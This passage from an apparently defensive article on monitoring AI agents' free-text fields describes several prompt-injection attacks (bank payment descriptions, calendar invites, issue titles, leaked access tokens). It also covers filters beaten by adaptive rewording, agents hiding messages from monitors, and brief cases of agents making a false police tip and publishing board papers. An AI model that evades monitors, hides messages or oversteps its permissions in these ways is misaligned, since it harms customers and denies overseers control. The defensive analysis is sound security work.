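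AUSTRAC's guide also covers criminals who use payment descriptions to talk to each other. They are a closer parallel to agents hiding messages, because neither side wants to be noticed. The bank's published model was built to find abuse and does not look for these criminals. A lack of replies can indicate harassment, but that sign would be absent if two criminals were answering each other. The banks' progress against abuse is therefore weak evidence that similar monitoring would find an agent's hidden messages. A company that wanted to train a model on such messages would first have to find examples without a victim to report them.

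## How monitoring can be extended to these fields

Because there are no victims to report leaks, a company has to examine its own systems to find the fields that need attention. Measures that keep text away from the agent are a sensible place to start because they leave less to monitor.

### Listing and ranking the fields

A company can start with the agent's list of tools, since each tool's inputs show where the agent can write and its outputs show what the agent reads. A week of tool-call logs then shows which fields the agent uses in practice. For each field, the company records whether outsiders can write in it and whether they can read what the agent writes there. The table gives this record for the kettle shop, with the riskiest field first.

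| Field | Can outsiders write in it? | Can outsiders read what the agent writes? | First measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public ticket comment | Yes | Yes | Check each comment before the agent posts it |
| Calendar description | Yes, by sending an invitation | Yes, if they are guests | Stop the agent from adding outside guests |
| Internal ticket note | Not directly, but an agent may copy a customer's claim into it | No, but other agents act on it | Record who made each claim |
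| Payment reference | Yes, by paying the shop | Only if the agent can make payments | Leave it out of the agent's context |
| Payment metadata | Not directly, but the shop's code may copy in a gift message | No | Leave it out of the agent's context |

Ranking the fields takes little effort, but the list goes out of date whenever someone connects a new program or a vendor adds a tool to an MCP server. Software can compare the agent's tools with the approved list every night and report any differences. The list can also be wrong about who reads a field. Zendesk, for example, stores ticket summaries in a field that reply templates can use, so text that looks internal may end up in an email to a customer.

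The exercise often shows that an agent can reach more than it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. Narrowing that access is an easy improvement, but it would not have stopped Miggo's attack, in which Gemini read only its own user's calendar.

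### Keeping text away from the model

After its test of the banking assistant, Blue41 recommended passing the model only the fields that a question requires. If a customer asks how much she spent in October, the model needs only dates and amounts, so the software can leave out the payment descriptions. An instruction planted in a description then never reaches the model.

Without payment descriptions, the assistant can answer fewer questions, so the bank has to offer a second tool that includes them for customers who ask what a payment was for. An attacker could exploit this by sending a puzzling one-cent payment that makes the customer ask. Blue41 confirmed that the bank's fixes worked in combination but did not report how much each contributed, so it is unclear how much protection this one gives.

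When an agent needs information from a free-text field, the company can sometimes convert the text into fixed values before the agent reads it. In the refund example, the shop could replace the support agent's note with a short form that has an order number, a reason from a list, and a box showing whether the claim comes from the customer or shop policy. The billing agent would then see that the customer had made the claim.

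A planted instruction could still make the support agent tick the wrong box, but the agent could not pass the instruction's wording on to the billing agent. The protection disappears if the form has an "other" box that accepts any text. Without such a box, the agent can't describe unusual problems, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

### Scanning each tool call

An agent uses tool calls both to get the text it needs and to write text of its own. A scanner that checks these calls can inspect the text in both directions, even in a program that the company's data-loss prevention software doesn't cover.

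*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests two simple filters of this kind, each a language model with a fixed prompt. The Minimizer checks what the agent is about to send to a tool and removes private details that the user's task doesn't require. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns and leaves out anything that looks like a planted instruction. The table shows how an agent running on GPT-4o performed on AgentDojo with and without these filters. It also includes earlier published results for CaMeL, the design that separates the model that reads outside text from the model that plans.

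| Defence | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Both filters | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% |

The Minimizer mainly helped against data theft, and it also deleted details that the agent needed. The Sanitizer did better on both counts.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing it as "perfect security" on four benchmarks. On one of them, Agent Security Bench, 16.33% of attacks succeeded with the Sanitizer on. The researchers also wrote harder attacks for AgentDojo's tasks in Slack, the workplace chat program, and 30% of those succeeded. Some disguised the instruction as trustworthy metadata. Others came from a language model that had information about the defence and used feedback on failed attempts to revise its attack over ten rounds.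 The same attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor, a competing filter.

The fields that most need a filter are also the easiest places to learn how to get past it. Someone who can open support tickets and read the agent's replies can try one wording, see the result and try another. A stranger who fills in a web form gets no such feedback.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks make weak defences look good, because many of their attacks use rigid wording that a filter can easily recognise. They also found scoring errors. Agent Security Bench gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents had not chosen them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9%. In AgentDojo, some planted text overwrote information that the task required,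 such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed even if it ignored the attack. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether agents do useful work, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

A company should therefore test a filter on its own tickets before relying on it, and the test should include attacks written specifically to beat that filter.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks how the text affects the agent. When a tool returns outside text, the software reruns the agent's next step with a cleaned version of that text, without carrying out any actions. If the agent had proposed sending an email and still does in the rerun, the user's request is probably the reason. If it no longer does, the outside text was probably the cause, so the software cleans the text and lets the agent continue.

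With AgentSentry in place, no attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark. However, each check needs several extra runs of the model, and AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases, or two to five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Ninety-seven tasks is a small sample for predicting how often it would interrupt real work.

### How many alerts a scanner produces

When harmful writes are rare, even a tiny error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose a large company's agents make one million writes a day, ten of them harmful. Its scanner detects 99% of harmful writes and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches about ten harmful writes and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 84 hours a day, which would require more than ten full-time staff.

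Now suppose the company scans only writes that the agent makes after reading outside text and that an outsider can read, and these are 2% of the total. If all ten harmful writes are among them, the scanner still catches about ten but produces only about 20 false alerts. One in three alerts is then real, and reviewing them all takes two and a half hours. To get the same ratio while scanning every write, the company would need a scanner that wrongly flags only one in 50,000 harmless writes.

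The narrower check misses some problems. Cyberhaven's agents published board papers without reading anything from an attacker, and a false refund claim can do damage in a note that no outsider sees. If half of the harmful writes fall outside the 2%, the scanner catches about five and never scans the other five. The 2% figure also varies by business. At a help desk, nearly every public reply meets both conditions, so the company would save much less work.

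### Labels that follow the data

Software can pick out the writes that meet both conditions only if it tracks what the agent has read. A *provenance label* is a tag that stays with a piece of data and records its source and how far the company trusts it. In *information-flow control*, software checks these labels before data reaches a tool and blocks certain combinations. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents.

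SPA makes a complete plan before any outside text arrives. The planning model receives the user's request, the list of available tools, and short descriptions of results saved from earlier requests, but not the results themselves. It writes a plan from six kinds of step: load a saved result, call a tool, have a second model process some text, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. Ordinary code checks the plan and carries it out exactly. The second model reads the outside text, but it has no tools and can't change the plan.

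If Marta asks for a summary of the stranger's ticket, the plan is to fetch the ticket, summarise it and show her the summary. The hidden instruction might distort the summary, but it can't make the agent post another customer's address, because the plan has no step that looks up an address or posts a comment.

A fixed plan is not enough if the outside text supplies a value that the plan uses. Suppose Marta asks the agent to tell the sender where their order is, and the sender has put another customer's order number in the email. The reply would reveal that customer's delivery details, even though the plan is sensible and the email contains no instruction for a scanner to find.

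SPA's labels are meant for this problem. Each value has one label for how confidential it is and another for how far the company trusts it. When a step combines several values, the result gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. With numbered levels, the rule is:

(c₁, t₁) combined with (c₂, t₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(t₁, t₂))

Each tool has a maximum confidentiality and a minimum trust level for its inputs. If any step would break either limit, SPA rejects the whole plan before running any of it. Rewording text doesn't remove its label, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Likewise, if an untrusted email determines whether a refund happens, SPA treats the refund step as untrusted.

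In the example, the order number from the email is labeled (0, 0), meaning neither confidential nor trusted. The shop's order records are labeled (1, 1), so the delivery details the agent looks up with that number are labeled (1, 0). If the tool for posting public comments accepts only confidentiality 0, SPA rejects the plan.

But it would also reject the plan for an honest customer asking about her own order, because SPA sets these limits for each tool and both replies use the same tool. Raising the limit to 1 would let the customer get her answer, but it would also let the stranger get the stolen details. The shop would also need ordinary code to check that the order belongs to the person who opened the ticket. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could similarly let an explicit check raise a value's trust level.

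SPA was tested with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attack runs. The tasks were also split into series of linked requests, in which later requests reuse earlier results. One version of SPA hid the real tool descriptions from the planning model in case an attacker had written them.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, single requests | Successful attacks, single requests | Tasks completed, linked requests | Successful attacks, linked requests |
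| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan first, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plan first, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, with label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Even without label checks, only four of the 949 attacks on single requests succeeded, all in banking tasks. The checks stopped those four but cut the share of completed tasks by almost half. They rejected about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted text to a tool that required trusted input, and much ordinary office work does that. Hiding the tool descriptions hurt task completion even more, because SPA usually failed to match its plan to the real tools.

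On these numbers alone, the benefits of the label checks hardly justify their drawbacks, but the test used planted instructions, which a fixed plan already resists, and it did little to test attacks that supply a false value or wait in saved results. Girrens and Wang acknowledge the second weakness. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to another. The SPA test partly addresses this gap by linking requests, but each series runs within a single session.

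A company can get part of the benefit with less work. Its software can record when an agent has read outside text and, from then on, apply Willison's rule that a person must approve any write an outsider can read. This rule doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text. At a help desk it would delay almost every reply, so the company could waive approval when every record the agent opened belongs to the person who submitted the ticket. That exception depends on knowing who the customer is, so it should not apply when Zendesk warns that the named user might not have sent the message.

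### Watching for unusual behaviour

Checking labels requires control over the agent's software, which customers who buy a ready-made agent often lack. Behavioural monitoring needs only a record of what the agent does. Blue41 builds a profile of each assistant's usual data sources, tools and replies, and looks for changes such as an outside web address in a reply or the absence of information the assistant normally shows.

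Failed tool calls are another possible sign of an attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so their failures may reveal it early. But some attackers can practise elsewhere. Khan tested his issue title on his own copy of Cline's project, where Cline could not have seen a failed attempt.

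Behavioural monitoring should work best for an agent with a narrow job. A banking assistant that only answers questions about transactions has little reason to ask a customer to log in again, so Blue41's phishing message would stand out. A support agent posts comments all day, so another comment would look normal, but opening a second customer's record while working on a ticket would be suspicious. Model updates can also change an agent's behaviour and trigger false alarms. Blue41's account of the bank attack gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

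### Planting decoy records

A company can also plant fake records that no legitimate task should use, such as a customer whose email address appears nowhere else. If the address turns up in a ticket comment, or if someone sends a message to it, data has probably leaked. The message would reveal the leak even if the data left through a field the company had forgotten to list. False alerts should be rare as long as staff keep the fake records out of mailing lists and bulk reports.

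Decoys detect bulk theft much better than small leaks. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 customer records are fake and an agent leaks 100 records at random, the chance that at least one is fake is about 64%. If the agent leaks a single record, the chance is 1%. A summary of someone's meetings, like the one in Miggo's attack, might contain no decoy.

Fake access tokens can help in a similar way. In the Supabase demonstration, a fake token in the table would have leaked with the real ones, and any attempt to use it would have alerted the company. By then the attacker would also have had the real tokens, so the company would have needed to replace them quickly.

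### Reviewing a sample

People can read a random sample of what agents write, including text that no scanner has flagged, but this is a poor way to find attacks. If ten writes in a million were harmful, someone who read 1,000 a day would find one about every 100 days. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen writes are all harmless, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in a thousand is harmful. At a million writes a day, there could still be almost 1,000 harmful ones each day.

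Sampling is better at finding common mistakes, such as an agent routinely telling customers more than they need to know. Reviewers need to see which records the agent opened. They also read customers' private messages, so the privacy limits for content logs apply here too.

A company can add test attacks to its stream of tickets to find out whether its scanners and reviewers notice them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, similarly recommends validating monitors as well as running them. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

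### Scanning everything or restricting the agent

Security researchers disagree about whether to rely mainly on scanning text or on restricting what agents can do. Bhagwatkar and colleagues make a good case for scanning. Their Sanitizer works with existing agents, needs no separate rules for each task, and allowed an agent to complete many more tasks than CaMeL did. NIST (2026) also favours continuous monitoring and updating for AI security, citing a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

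David C argues for limiting what the agent can do with safeguards in ordinary code, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets past a filter. One recommended safeguard is to reduce the agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, much like the shrinking rule that developers discussed on Hacker News. David C adds that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

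For private data, the case for restrictions is stronger. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of getting past a scanner, an attacker who sends 100 versions has about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Rewording the request doesn't help the attacker if ordinary code prevents the agent from sending a customer any record that belongs to someone else.

Restrictions protect only against actions that someone thought to forbid, which is why Claude's instructions did not prevent the false police tip. A scanner or reviewer might catch an agent's false statement even if it breaks no permission rule. Supporters of restrictions and supporters of monitoring accept some of each other's measures. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes, and Blue41 recommends limiting the links and actions available to an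 assistant.

### Who can act, and what official guidance asks

A company that builds its own agent controls the tool calls and can apply nearly all of these measures itself. A company that uses Zendesk's agent depends on Zendesk to check a comment before the agent saves it, or to log which other records the agent opened. That company can still decide which systems to connect, reduce the agent's permissions, plant decoys and review samples.

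The six-agency guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, divides the work similarly. Developers and vendors are the main audience for its advice on filters for planted instructions, data-loss prevention tuned to agents, and readable logs of tool use. Its advice on continuous monitoring and human approval is for vendors and the organisations that operate agents. Customers should therefore ask about filters and logs before buying an agent, because they may not be able to add them later.

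The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend security controls at every point where information enters or leaves an agent system. This would cover free-text fields, though the recommendation isn't specific to them. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, and Cyberhaven's results support that advice.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of major software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, according to David C. The six agencies recommend using OWASP's work to identify threats, but warn that its 2025 list for language models may not fully cover attacks specific to agents. They also point readers to OWASP's separate list for agents.

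NIST's guidance on agents is still in progress. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. So far it has published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft of either agent version. (US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, so the title does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.)

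Most organisations that advised NIST on agent security wanted it to extend its existing frameworks rather than create new ones (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). A more recent NIST draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), proposes common terms for attacks on AI systems and for ways to limit the damage. NIST (2026) says this edition focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

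The strictest advice in the six-agency guidance is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. That would rule out many help-desk agents already on the market, because they read customers' names, addresses and orders. A company that uses one anyway can at least limit each conversation to the records of the customer who started it.
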